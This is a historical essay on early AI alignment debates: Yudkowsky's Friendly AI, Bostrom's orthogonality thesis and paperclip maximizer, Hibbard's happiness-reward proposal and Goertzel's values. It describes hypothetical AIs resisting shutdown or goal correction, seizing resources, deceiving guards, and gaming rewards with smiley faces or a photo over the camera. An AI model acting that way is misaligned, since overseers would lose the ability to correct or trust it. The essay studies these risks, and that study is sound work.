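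Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive in either case. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. So he began working out how to write a morality into a machine, at first only to repair his old argument. He later thought his motives had mattered less than the work, which made him think about morality in technical detail for the first time.

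His message to Powers supports part of this account, because in it he attached just such a fallback to the old hope of moral discovery. The archive can't confirm a private thought about a donor. If he had that thought after the institute's founding on 27 July, he had less than six weeks to develop it before offering the fallback on the list.

In the essay, Yudkowsky presents the discovery as "one tiny lonely thought", but Bostrom had made much the same objection to him in 1998, and so had Fabulich in 1999. Yudkowsky may have forgotten these exchanges, or may have taken the objection seriously only when it concerned someone he felt he owed something.

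The phrase "inevitable benevolence" also simplifies his earlier position. It fits what he wrote in 1996, but by September 1998 he had accepted that the ultimate good might involve using people for their atoms. In another of the 2008 essays, he recalled assuming until about 2000 that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. Yet his messages from 1998 onwards describe machines that kill everyone, a possibility the recollection leaves out. The two are consistent if he meant that AI could not endanger what was truly valuable.

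In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the real break later, after he had drafted a paper on general intelligence in 2002. While writing a science-fiction story, he imagined a physical device that forced a particular outcome without thinking. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future towards a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does so an "optimization process". Such a process could steer towards any outcome, depending on which it ranked highest, and nothing in how it worked required the ranking to be good.

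Yudkowsky wrote that he realized only then that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Clemmensen had described a very similar machine to the Extropians list in September 1996.

Yudkowsky warned readers that he was unsure of the order of these events and even of the years. People who were present had already corrected him once, and he couldn't bear to reread his old writing. One reader replied to the essay that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in "late 2000 or early 2001". That date is slightly too early, since even version 0.9 did not appear until April 2001. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the last step to 2003.

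In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had avoided changing his plans for six years and finally had to admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." A reader who took this to mean late 2002 found a message Yudkowsky had written on 9 December of that year. In it, he said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence if anyone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year to start, but that his institute worked on AI because nobody would and computers kept getting faster. The reader asked whether he had written this before or after his realisation, since the message alone didn't make that clear.

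## The claim that a superintelligence's goals come from its design

When Yudkowsky told Reeves in September 2000 that an AI might be friendly because its programmers had put that goal there, he left open how much their choice would settle. People who say that a machine's goals come from its design may mean any of three things:

- The possibility claim: designers can give a superintelligence any of a very wide range of goals, whether good, bad or pointless.
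- The source claim: whatever goals it has will be the ones its design produces. Intelligence won't add good ones by itself.
- The success claim: designers will manage to give it the goals they intend.

If somebody can build a superintelligence with a pointless goal, then superintelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence. The claim that a superintelligence's goals come from its design adds that it can get good goals only through that design.

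Neither claim implies that designers will succeed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles an hour in 1940, four months after it opened. It fell because of its design, though its designers had expected it to stand. Anyone reassured that a machine's goals come from its design is probably assuming that its designers will succeed.

### What evolution put into people

Yudkowsky (2000) described a mental exercise in *Disanthropic thinking*, a January post to the Extropians list. He tried to remove from his picture of a mind everything specific to "human minds" or "evolved minds" and keep only what belongs to "minds in general". Much of *Creating Friendly AI* applies this exercise to the motives that people expected machines to have.

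Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine walking up to a young AI and punching it in the nose. A person's blood would race and his hands would form fists before he had time to think. The AI has no such reflex, and might conclude only that it shouldn't stand there next time. Before it thought of punching back, it would have to work out that:

1. The human threw the punch on purpose, to damage the AI.
2. The two of them are like opponents in chess, where each wants to prevent whatever the other wants.
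3. People are less likely to hit someone who hits back.
4. Avoiding further punches would help the AI achieve something it already wants.

Humans retaliate without first working out whether it helps, because their ancestors did better when they retaliated. An AI might conclude that retaliation is useful, especially if it had read about people, but it would treat retaliation as a means and drop it when it stopped being useful.

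Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it favoured minds whose goals revolve around themselves. He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory. If a man who hates the AI pulls out one gigabyte, it notices that it is short of memory and that the traffic may suffer, but nothing makes it take the attack personally. Resentment of rulers also evolved. For millions of years, status in the tribe helped decide who got food and mates, so people came to notice exploitation and to want to replace the chief.

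Evolution even favoured some honest mistakes. A would-be chief who overrates himself can make grand promises without lying, which helps him because his neighbours are good at detecting lies. An AI with no such ancestors would have no particular tendency to overrate itself. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-centred set of goals is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so programmers wouldn't have to suppress selfishness in a machine unless something had put it there.

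The same is true of kindness. An AI roughly as powerful as people would have reason to get along with them whatever its goals, because they could help or hurt it. Yudkowsky pointed out that this holds even if its ultimate goal is to exterminate humanity. But people also stay loyal to friends who can no longer do anything for them, and he thought an AI would do this only if its programmers had designed it to. In his example, a traffic controller that valued only getting people places quickly might start running over pedestrians, without malice, because it had never considered that this was bad.

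In 1996 Yudkowsky expected machines to replace evolved instincts with an ethics they found for themselves. By 2001 he thought programmers would have to supply the replacement.

The argument is strongest for complicated instincts. Human retaliation depends on who struck the blow, how hard, and who is watching, and a program won't acquire such a complicated instinct by accident. It is weaker for simple behaviour that serves many purposes. The traffic controller could resist being switched off without a survival instinct, because it can't direct traffic when it is off.

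Engineers can also give a machine human motives accidentally. Yudkowsky considered this risk for AIs bred by artificial selection. He argued that to reproduce people's self-serving beliefs, breeders would need a society of AIs that competed, lied, and gave away their lies through something like facial expressions. This is a good argument about breeding, but a machine trained on human writing can learn to imitate human traits, including resentment and self-justification, without repeating the evolution that produced them.

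### How one goal produces others

In the design that Yudkowsky proposed, friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI values everything else as a means to it. It would never have to weigh friendliness against improving itself, because improving itself would be worth doing only in so far as it led to more friendliness. In the simplest case,

value of a step = chance that it leads to the goal × value of the goal.

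In one of his examples, a step has an 83 per cent chance of leading to a result worth 14.81, so the step is worth 12.29. If the AI learns that the result is worth only 10.06, the value of the step falls to 8.35. Subgoals can therefore change constantly while the supergoal stays the same. Subgoals also depend on beliefs, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

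An AI can go badly wrong if it values each step of a plan only by the step that follows. In what Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, which resembles Minsky's example of the Goldbach conjecture, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. Suppose helping the person who asked is worth 100, a proof has a 90 per cent chance of helping him, and the giant computer has a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Multiplying these figures gives the computer a value of about 89. But building the computer kills him, so the proof can't help him. The AI would detect this if it checked the whole plan against its supergoal.

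Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI able to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to make this check. He also expected programmers to see many harmless mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first, but these would warn them only if the AI errs in similar ways when it is weak and when it is strong. The check is also useless if the programmers have made the proof itself the supergoal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

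Some subgoals serve almost any supergoal, and Yudkowsky called these convergent. A machine whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake would both benefit from more knowledge and computing power. Each would also benefit if a capable mind that shares its goals continued to exist, and the simplest way to ensure this is to survive. Yudkowsky's list also included turning human bodies into computers. The gain might be extremely small, but a machine whose goals don't refer to people at all has no reason to give it up, as Clemmensen had suggested in 1996.

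A machine whose goal is to end its existence is an exception, since it won't try to survive, and so is one whose task can be finished for good, since it has no reason to continue afterwards. Yudkowsky also didn't think convergent subgoals would corrupt a Friendly AI, because he expected it to reject any step that defeated its supergoal. But convergent subgoals make a mistake in the supergoal much more dangerous, because a machine with a silly goal may need the same resources as one with an ambitious goal.

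### Why a machine would keep its goals

An AI that can rewrite its own program could also rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky argued that it would decide whether to do so in the same way that it decides everything else, by predicting the results and judging them by its present goals. Suppose a friendly AI considers becoming a machine that only calculates digits of π:

| | Help given to people | Digits calculated |
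|---|---|---|
| **Stays friendly** | 90 | 0 |
| **Changes its goal** | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

The AI decides using only the first column, so it doesn't change itself. If it did, it would later judge the change a great success, but that later judgement doesn't affect the decision.

This also counters Yudkowsky's 1998 expectation that arbitrary goals would fade as a mind rewrote itself. A mind has reason to keep a goal even without an outside justification for it, because losing the goal would make it less likely to achieve what it now wants. But a machine with a harmful goal has the same reason to protect it. If the programmers discover their mistake after the machine has become powerful, it may not let them correct it.

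For this reason, Yudkowsky's list of convergent subgoals to avoid included preserving the current supergoals. He wanted the AI to be uncertain about its supergoals and to treat what the programmers had written as evidence of what friendliness is. "Code has no privileged status," he wrote. If programmers wrote a craving for ice cream into such an AI, this would have no more effect than sending it a message recommending the craving.

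He therefore gave more weight to the AI's wish to learn what friendliness is than to any list of friendly actions. Programmers would almost certainly make errors, and an AI that wanted to get friendliness right could help find them.

Yudkowsky used probability theory to show how such an AI might learn from its programmers. In his example, the AI initially gives the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries a 10 per cent chance of being true. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 10,000, and in 9,000 of those a programmer tells the AI so. The claim is false in the other 90,000, and a programmer says it is true in only 9 of them. If the AI hears a programmer say the claim is true, it must be in one of these 9,009 worlds. The claim is true in 9,000 of them, so the AI's estimate rises to 99.9 per cent.

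The result depends on how often the AI expects the programmers to be wrong. If it expected a false assurance in 9,000 of the 90,000 worlds, hearing the claim would raise its estimate to only 50 per cent. But its confidence in the programmers also comes from the programmers, which Yudkowsky called "an unfortunate circularity". He answered that the AI could test them. If a fifth of the statements they called 99 per cent certain turned out to be false, it would learn to read "99 per cent" as 80. The AI can test claims about curiosity this way by seeing whether discoveries follow, but it is less clear what it could observe that would show its programmers were wrong about what is friendly.

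An AI that knows its goals may be faulty also has a reason to accept safeguards. Yudkowsky proposed that it should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. He reasoned that if a young AI decided that hiding them was justified, it would more probably have malfunctioned than have found a good exception. The AI should therefore be willing to help its programmers build a record of its thoughts that it could not later alter. But these measures depend on the AI's cooperation, and he warned, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

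### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom brought these arguments to academic readers in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed sudden ways such life could go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

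Bostrom gave the example of programmers who mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal, an error that Yudkowsky thought would take gibbering stupidity. They tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom also described a case in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and gives it exactly the goals they want, so that the whole future reflects the group's peculiar values. The success claim would be true in this case, but that would do little for everyone else. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though this figure covered every danger on his list, including engineered viruses and asteroids.

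Bostrom (2003) made the claim more directly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's "original motivations". He saw nothing implausible in a machine whose supergoal was to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. He recommended making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal, and thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He thought these benefits might be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

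In the same paper, Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral thinking, to the extent that moral questions have answers that reasoning and evidence can establish. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason in 1996 for expecting the machines to be good. If a superintelligence could think better about morality than people, it may seem odd that Bostrom still wanted its designers to choose its motives.

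The two positions are consistent if moral ability means answering moral questions correctly. A barrister can see which side ought to win a case and still work hard for the other. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might try to win its guards' trust by writing the best book on ethics they had ever read. The positions are also consistent if moral beliefs motivate the machine somewhat, as long as its original goal motivates it more.

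The claim that a superintelligence's goals come from its design conflicts with the claim that it would discover moral truths only if recognising a moral truth is enough to overrule every other goal. In that case, the designers' choice would matter only until the machine had worked out its ethics. Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear top goal has no reason to replace it, since that would make the goal less likely to succeed. This won't persuade someone who thinks moral knowledge motivates any mind that has it, and who therefore denies that the agent would decide by consulting its old goal. Bostrom has the better case, since he at least describes how a machine could choose without moral beliefs having any effect. His opponent needs to explain how a true belief about ethics would control a program that ranks its options by the number of paperclips they produce.

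Bostrom suggested that people could still use a superintelligence's moral ability by asking it to help work out what they really intended by a request, so they wouldn't always have to define its goal in detail. But this requires a machine that already has the goal of helping them, because one without that goal could mislead them.

Despite these dangers, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected people to face its risks sooner or later, and thought it could protect them from other dangers, above all the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If each technology carried a 20 per cent risk of destroying humanity, and superintelligence came first and went well, it would remove the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk would be 20 per cent. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both, for a total risk of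 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). But if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence to 40 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. His advice therefore depends on how careful people can be while moving quickly.

### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known example in the 2003 paper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips suit the argument because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because the goal seems harmless and arouses little emotion. A machine that wanted to win wars would be frightening for other reasons. The example works as follows:

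1. Programmers give the machine its goal, and it begins by improving the factory.
2. It improves its own intelligence, since a cleverer machine can find ways to make more paperclips.
3. It stops people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips.
4. When it runs short of metal, it turns the rest of the Earth into paperclip factories, and then larger and larger parts of space.

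The programmers chose only the goal, and the machine worked out the rest. It doesn't hate anyone. It may have understood what its makers wanted and know that they would be horrified, but its goal gives it no reason to care.

People would be in danger mainly because they live on the Earth, use its energy, and might interfere with the machine. Their bodies would be a poor source of material. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips, while the Earth contains about 2 × 10²⁷ grams.

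A more modest goal might be safer. A machine whose only goal was to make a million paperclips would have little reason to take over the solar system. But if the goal were worded as keeping a million paperclips in existence, the machine would have to guard them forever against rust, theft and melting.

The example supports the possibility claim, because nothing in the description seems contradictory, but it doesn't show that careful programmers are likely to build such a machine. Bostrom thought it might result from a big mistake by a well-meaning team. Yudkowsky later said he had meant something else, according to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*. In his version, people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on a goal that looks completely arbitrary to those people. The "paperclips" are microscopic shapes that happen to satisfy that arbitrary goal most efficiently.

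The difference matters for the success claim because Bostrom's programmers might have avoided the disaster by choosing a better goal, while Yudkowsky's might choose an excellent goal and still end up with a machine that pursues a different one.

### Who used the example first

The surviving texts show the example taking shape over about two years:

| Date | Text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | A 200-foot cheesecake, and a solar system turned into computers |
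| 2002 | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* | A solar system turned into a calculating device |
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky, message to the Extropians list | "an infinite number of paperclips" |
| 28 July–2 August 2003 | Bostrom, paper for a conference in Baden-Baden | As many paperclips as possible |
| June 2004 | Discussion on SL4 | The paperclip machine as a familiar idea |

Yudkowsky's March 2003 message is the earliest known public use of the paperclip example, by about four and a half months. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and didn't introduce them as a new idea, so he may have used them before. He remembered an earlier, more detailed message and in February 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message is known. The March 2003 message doesn't explain how the machine would get its goal, so it can't confirm his later account of what he meant.

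These dates don't establish who thought of the example first. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and he and Yudkowsky knew each other's work. The paper cites *Creating Friendly AI* but credits nobody for the paperclip example. LessWrong's encyclopedia has at different times traced it to Bostrom's paper, to conversations between the two men, and to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list.

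Sandberg may also have originated the example. According to Mindplex, he and Yudkowsky each said in their January 2026 debate that he might have done so, but its report mentions no dated text by Sandberg. On present evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to use the example in public and Bostrom made it well known, but any of the three could have thought of it first in conversation.

The idea is older than all these texts. In a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which the machines' rule to serve and protect people leads them to lobotomise anyone who resists. Clemmensen's machine of 1996 was an even closer example of it.

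### Machines that learn or rewrite their goals

The claim that a superintelligence's goals come from its design is easiest to believe when programmers have written the machine's goal down in one place. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals applies only to machines of this kind, which have a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clear top goal. He noted that people have competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument need not apply to them. He thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, but he did not show that engineers could build one.

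Critics often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that was curious for the sake of friendliness might come to find curiosity more interesting than friendliness. Something similar happens to people, as when a boy starts collecting stamps to please his father and is still collecting them thirty years after his father's death. Yudkowsky replied that human brains reinforce whatever brings pleasure, whereas his AI would value curiosity only while it expected curiosity to lead to friendliness. But he also said that the idea of a thought growing stronger in this way might make no sense outside neural networks. Neural networks are now the main way of building AI, and training does strengthen whatever has earned a good score, so his reply is much less reassuring about present systems.

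Yudkowsky took habits more seriously. In his example, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6.22 and 6.53 for eight weeks. When the programmer then asks at 7.13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen", because it has learned to begin with a six. Yudkowsky expected an intelligent AI to want to prevent such errors, since they would interfere with its goals. But he thought a habit that affected the AI's decisions about changing its own goals could cause a catastrophe, because the AI might no longer want to correct the result.

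Another difficulty is that an AI that learns from rewards might come to care about its count of successes and try to increase that count without limit. Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI would imagine a future in which its counter was enormous and people got no help, judge that future by its present supergoal, and think "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy". This is convincing if the supergoal already refers to people. But an AI taught only through rewards may have learned to want the rewards themselves, and would then see nothing wrong with that future.

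An AI might also lose its goals by accident. Bostrom claimed only that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. If an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its goals without noticing each time it rewrote itself, the chance of this happening at least once in a thousand rewrites would be about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted to make friendliness robust enough for the AI to repair such damage, using everything else it knew about its makers' intentions. But he wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could create lasting goals in an AI that began improving itself while it was still very stupid.

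The possibility claim still holds in all these cases, because they show that goals may be hard to set or keep, not that intelligence rules out certain goals. The source claim also holds if "design" includes the way a machine learns and everything it learns from, but that is much broader than the word's usual meaning. A child who grows up in Glasgow acquires a Glaswegian accent, which nobody designed, though its cause is obvious. The source claim then means only that a machine's goals have ordinary causes and that becoming more intelligent doesn't by itself make them good.

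Training a machine instead of writing its goals directly most weakens the claim that designers will succeed in giving it the goals they intend. A designer who writes down a goal has to describe it correctly, but one who chooses only the training method and the examples must also predict what goals the machine will learn from them. Yudkowsky eventually lost hope of doing this with present methods, and Mindplex reports that he now views Friendly AI as a failed project.

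### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom stated the possibility claim more generally and named it the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph on which a possible mind could occupy almost any point. He qualified the thesis with the words "more or less", because a very simple mind, for instance, might be unable to represent a very complicated goal.

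Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. This definition helps with the problem raised by his 2003 paper. Even if every fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

The thesis doesn't mention designers, and Bostrom dealt separately with how people might predict a superintelligence's goals. They might know that its designers had succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or that it began as a copy of a human mind and had kept some human motives. If they knew neither, they might predict only the subgoals that serve almost any final goal. People would now have to establish for each machine that its designers had succeeded.

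The Singularity Institute also came to emphasise the danger of superintelligence more than its promise. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, said the institute aimed to reduce the risk that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe.

Yudkowsky used the term "orthogonality thesis" more broadly in a list of statements he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. It covered the claims that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about, but assumed they all meant roughly the same thing.

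Even if internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them, were true, a machine that never made moral judgements could pursue the goal of making paperclips with great skill. An AI might also fail to be nice because of an ordinary programming error, even if every sufficiently wise mind would be kind.

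## Which goals to build in: happiness, growth or extrapolated wishes

If a superintelligence's goal would come from its design, someone had to choose it. *Creating Friendly AI* left much of that choice open, because its AI was supposed to learn from its programmers what friendliness is. Between 2001 and 2005, three SL4 participants made more specific proposals. Bill Hibbard wanted machines to value human happiness. Ben Goertzel preferred abstract values that a machine might keep as it outgrew humanity. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to work out what people would wish for if they were wiser.

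### Machines that love everyone

Hibbard worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's Laws of Robotics because laws are always ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead of laws, he wanted to give machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reward or punish an action and so teach a mind how to behave. The basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans", and engineers would install it in three steps:

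1. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers wire what these machines have learned into a more complex machine, so that human happiness rewards its behaviour and unhappiness punishes it.
3. The complex machine learns to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions also serve as rewards.

Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. Even a wish for human company could be a problem, since people sometimes want to be alone. He suggested instead rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it.

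Hibbard also saw that a machine built to maximize average happiness could have a reason to kill unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, their average is 6. If the person scoring 1 dies, the average rises to 8.5. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) proposed that machines keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, the death lowers the average to about 5.7, so the machine has no reason to cause it.

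In the same essay Hibbard borrowed a principle from the philosopher John Rawls and asked machines to do most for the least happy people, so that a majority couldn't gain by oppressing a minority. This conflicts with counting the dead, who score zero. Once anyone has died, a machine that considers only the lowest score can't raise it, whatever it does for the living. Hibbard noticed a similar difficulty with people who couldn't be consoled. By 2006 he was suggesting something like an average in which unhappiness counts for more than happiness, which avoids the problem.

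### Smiles without happiness

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on SL4 that Hibbard's machine could meet its goal by giving people a euphoria drug or by building "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He expected the machine to behave well while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, so early tests would not reveal the problem.

In a laboratory, smiles and happiness usually go together, so a machine that pursues one will seem to pursue the other. A powerful machine could produce smiles with far fewer resources than happy lives require. Suppose the resources that support one person would make a million smiling mannequins. Even if the machine counted each mannequin as only a hundredth of a person, the million would count as much as 10,000 people.

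Hibbard replied the next day that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with hunger, loneliness and drug addiction. He added that a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to value much more about her as it learns. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

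Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine that valued only the sound would accept a tape recording of it, however well it understood the difference between the recording and his wife.

In 2005 he called it absurd to think that people could recognise human happiness better than a superintelligence could. The next year Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of what to avoid. Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiley faces.

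Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart is different from sorting them as somebody intended. In his example, trainers show an AI some human smiles as good examples, and dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. Years later it comes across tiny smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it learned in training:

| | Rule A: only human smiles count | Rule B: anything smile-shaped counts |
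|---|---|---|
| **Smiling person (training)** | Good | Good |
| **Dog, cat, boat or car (training)** | Bad | Bad |
| **Tiny smiley face (met later)** | Bad | Good |

An AI that has learned rule B can tell the smiley faces from people, but nothing in its training made that difference matter. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* opens with Hibbard's original passage and makes the same objection.

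Hibbard's best reply was that trainers could reward the AI for classifying things as people do, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a human being. He also gave up hard-wiring the machine's recognition of happiness and wanted it to keep learning. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to recognizing human agreement, since a machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. He was right that agreement is one more signal a machine could fake. But Hibbard's change is an improvement while the machine is still weak, because people can correct its mistakes about smiley faces before it is able to make the faces itself.

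Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addressed part of the problem more formally by defining a machine's goal in terms of its learned model of the world. Suppose a machine watches a family through a camera. If its goal depends on what the camera shows, it can succeed by taping a photograph of smiling people over the lens. The photograph doesn't help if the goal depends on how happy the family is in the machine's model, because the family is no happier there. Defining the goal this way stops the machine from deceiving itself, but its designers still have to specify which things in the model count as happy people.

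### The argument about regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (9 May 2003), Hibbard attacked the Singularity Institute's approach. He complained that its guidelines used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. *Creating Friendly AI* defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could apply, and didn't specify what values would guide the machine until it became one.

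Above all, Hibbard thought the institute ignored politics. He expected corporations to build machines that pursued profit and governments to build machines that pursued military and political power. He believed that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them protect everyone.

Yudkowsky admitted the next day that his theory was incomplete, but on politics he answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values that represented humanity fairly, while anyone who didn't would destroy the world by accident. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also found it hard to believe that anyone who could master Friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power.

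In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected great intelligence to make machines good. Here he expected skill to have much the same effect on programmers. But a group that skilled might know how to cooperate and not want to. It might instead impose its own values on everyone, as Bostrom had warned in 2002.

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard answered three days later with a draft. It required any machine that learned and could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would judge that happiness. Weather models that didn't learn would be exempt, and harmless learning programs could apply for exemption.

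He outlined two ways to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project like the wartime Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked them into a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up international inspections. Under the milder version, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove they complied.

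A fixed limit like Hibbard's goes out of date quickly. He expected AI to appear in facilities like a Japanese supercomputer that performed 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. Reaching his limit would have taken 25 of those, but a single high-end AI chip can now do it.

The content of the rule is a more serious weakness. If Yudkowsky's objection was right, the law would have forced every builder to install the same dangerous goal. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design instead. But governments could use the same chip controls and inspections to enforce a better rule, or a ban.

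Goertzel thought the dispute was mainly about speed. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give voters time to become alarmed and politicians time to act. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that would improve themselves too quickly for either group to respond. He also thought Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard replied that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

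### Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked which values could still guide minds that had left human life far behind. By "Transcension" he meant a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology, whether fast or slow. He built up his answer by adding one value at a time:

- **Happiness.** A machine that maximised only this might turn the universe into a single endless wave of pleasure, with no thought or life in it.
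- **Growth.** By this he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Adding it rules out the endless wave, but Goertzel admitted that humans would probably not survive, since other uses of their matter might produce more happiness and growth.
- **Choice.** Beings should be able to choose their own future, including an unhappy or unchanging one.

He called the combination Voluntary Joyous Growth. Choice gives people some protection, but the machine has to weigh it against the other two values. Suppose it scores two futures for the Earth:

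| | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Total, equal weights | Total, choice counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave it to humans** | 3 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Use its matter for better minds** | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

Goertzel didn't set the weights for happiness, growth and choice. Humanity would lose the Earth if all three counted equally, but keep it if choice counted double. When two beings wanted incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth in the universe, which would often be the machine.

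He did not simply put people first, partly because he valued humanity more for the joy, growth and freedom it expressed than for its own sake. He also doubted that a rule such as "Be nice to humans" would survive as a machine repeatedly rewrote itself. He had the same doubt about "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for what people at their best wish they were, because it was a big, messy bundle of habits. Abstract principles seemed to him more likely to last, especially if they were "universal attractors", patterns that many different complex systems tend to settle into.

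Compassion was one of his examples. In a small tribe, people who keep their companions alive and healthy are themselves more likely to survive, so a moderate amount of compassion tends to evolve. But this explains only kindness towards people whose help one needs.

Goertzel's doubt about specific rules resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 claim that arbitrary goals would fade away, and the same objection applies, that a machine has reason to protect whatever goal it already has. An accidental error could damage an abstract goal as easily as a specific rule. Goertzel offered only a "strong feeling" in support of his view, and proposed to test it on simple self-modifying programs.

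He also thought a machine probably wouldn't seize all available resources unless somebody had programmed it with a lust for power. This overlooks the machine Clemmensen described in 1996, which would seek computing power only as a means to an end.

Goertzel couldn't guarantee that humans would be able to go on living as they were, so he considered what to tell the public. Builders could lie, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against their will. He chose persuasion. He wanted researchers to experiment with AIs less intelligent than people, publish what they found, and then follow one of two plans, both of which ended with the step "Hope for the best!" If self-improving machines looked too dangerous, researchers should build an "AI Big Brother", a stable machine somewhat smarter than humans that would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology. Otherwise they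 should build an "AI Buddha", teach it good values and let it grow.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three months later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a machine should find its goal by consulting an idealised version of humanity. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision. Giving him box B would respect his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The machine would do something similar for everyone:

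1. It models the minds of all the people now living. Whether chimpanzees should count is left for humanity's extrapolated wishes to settle later.
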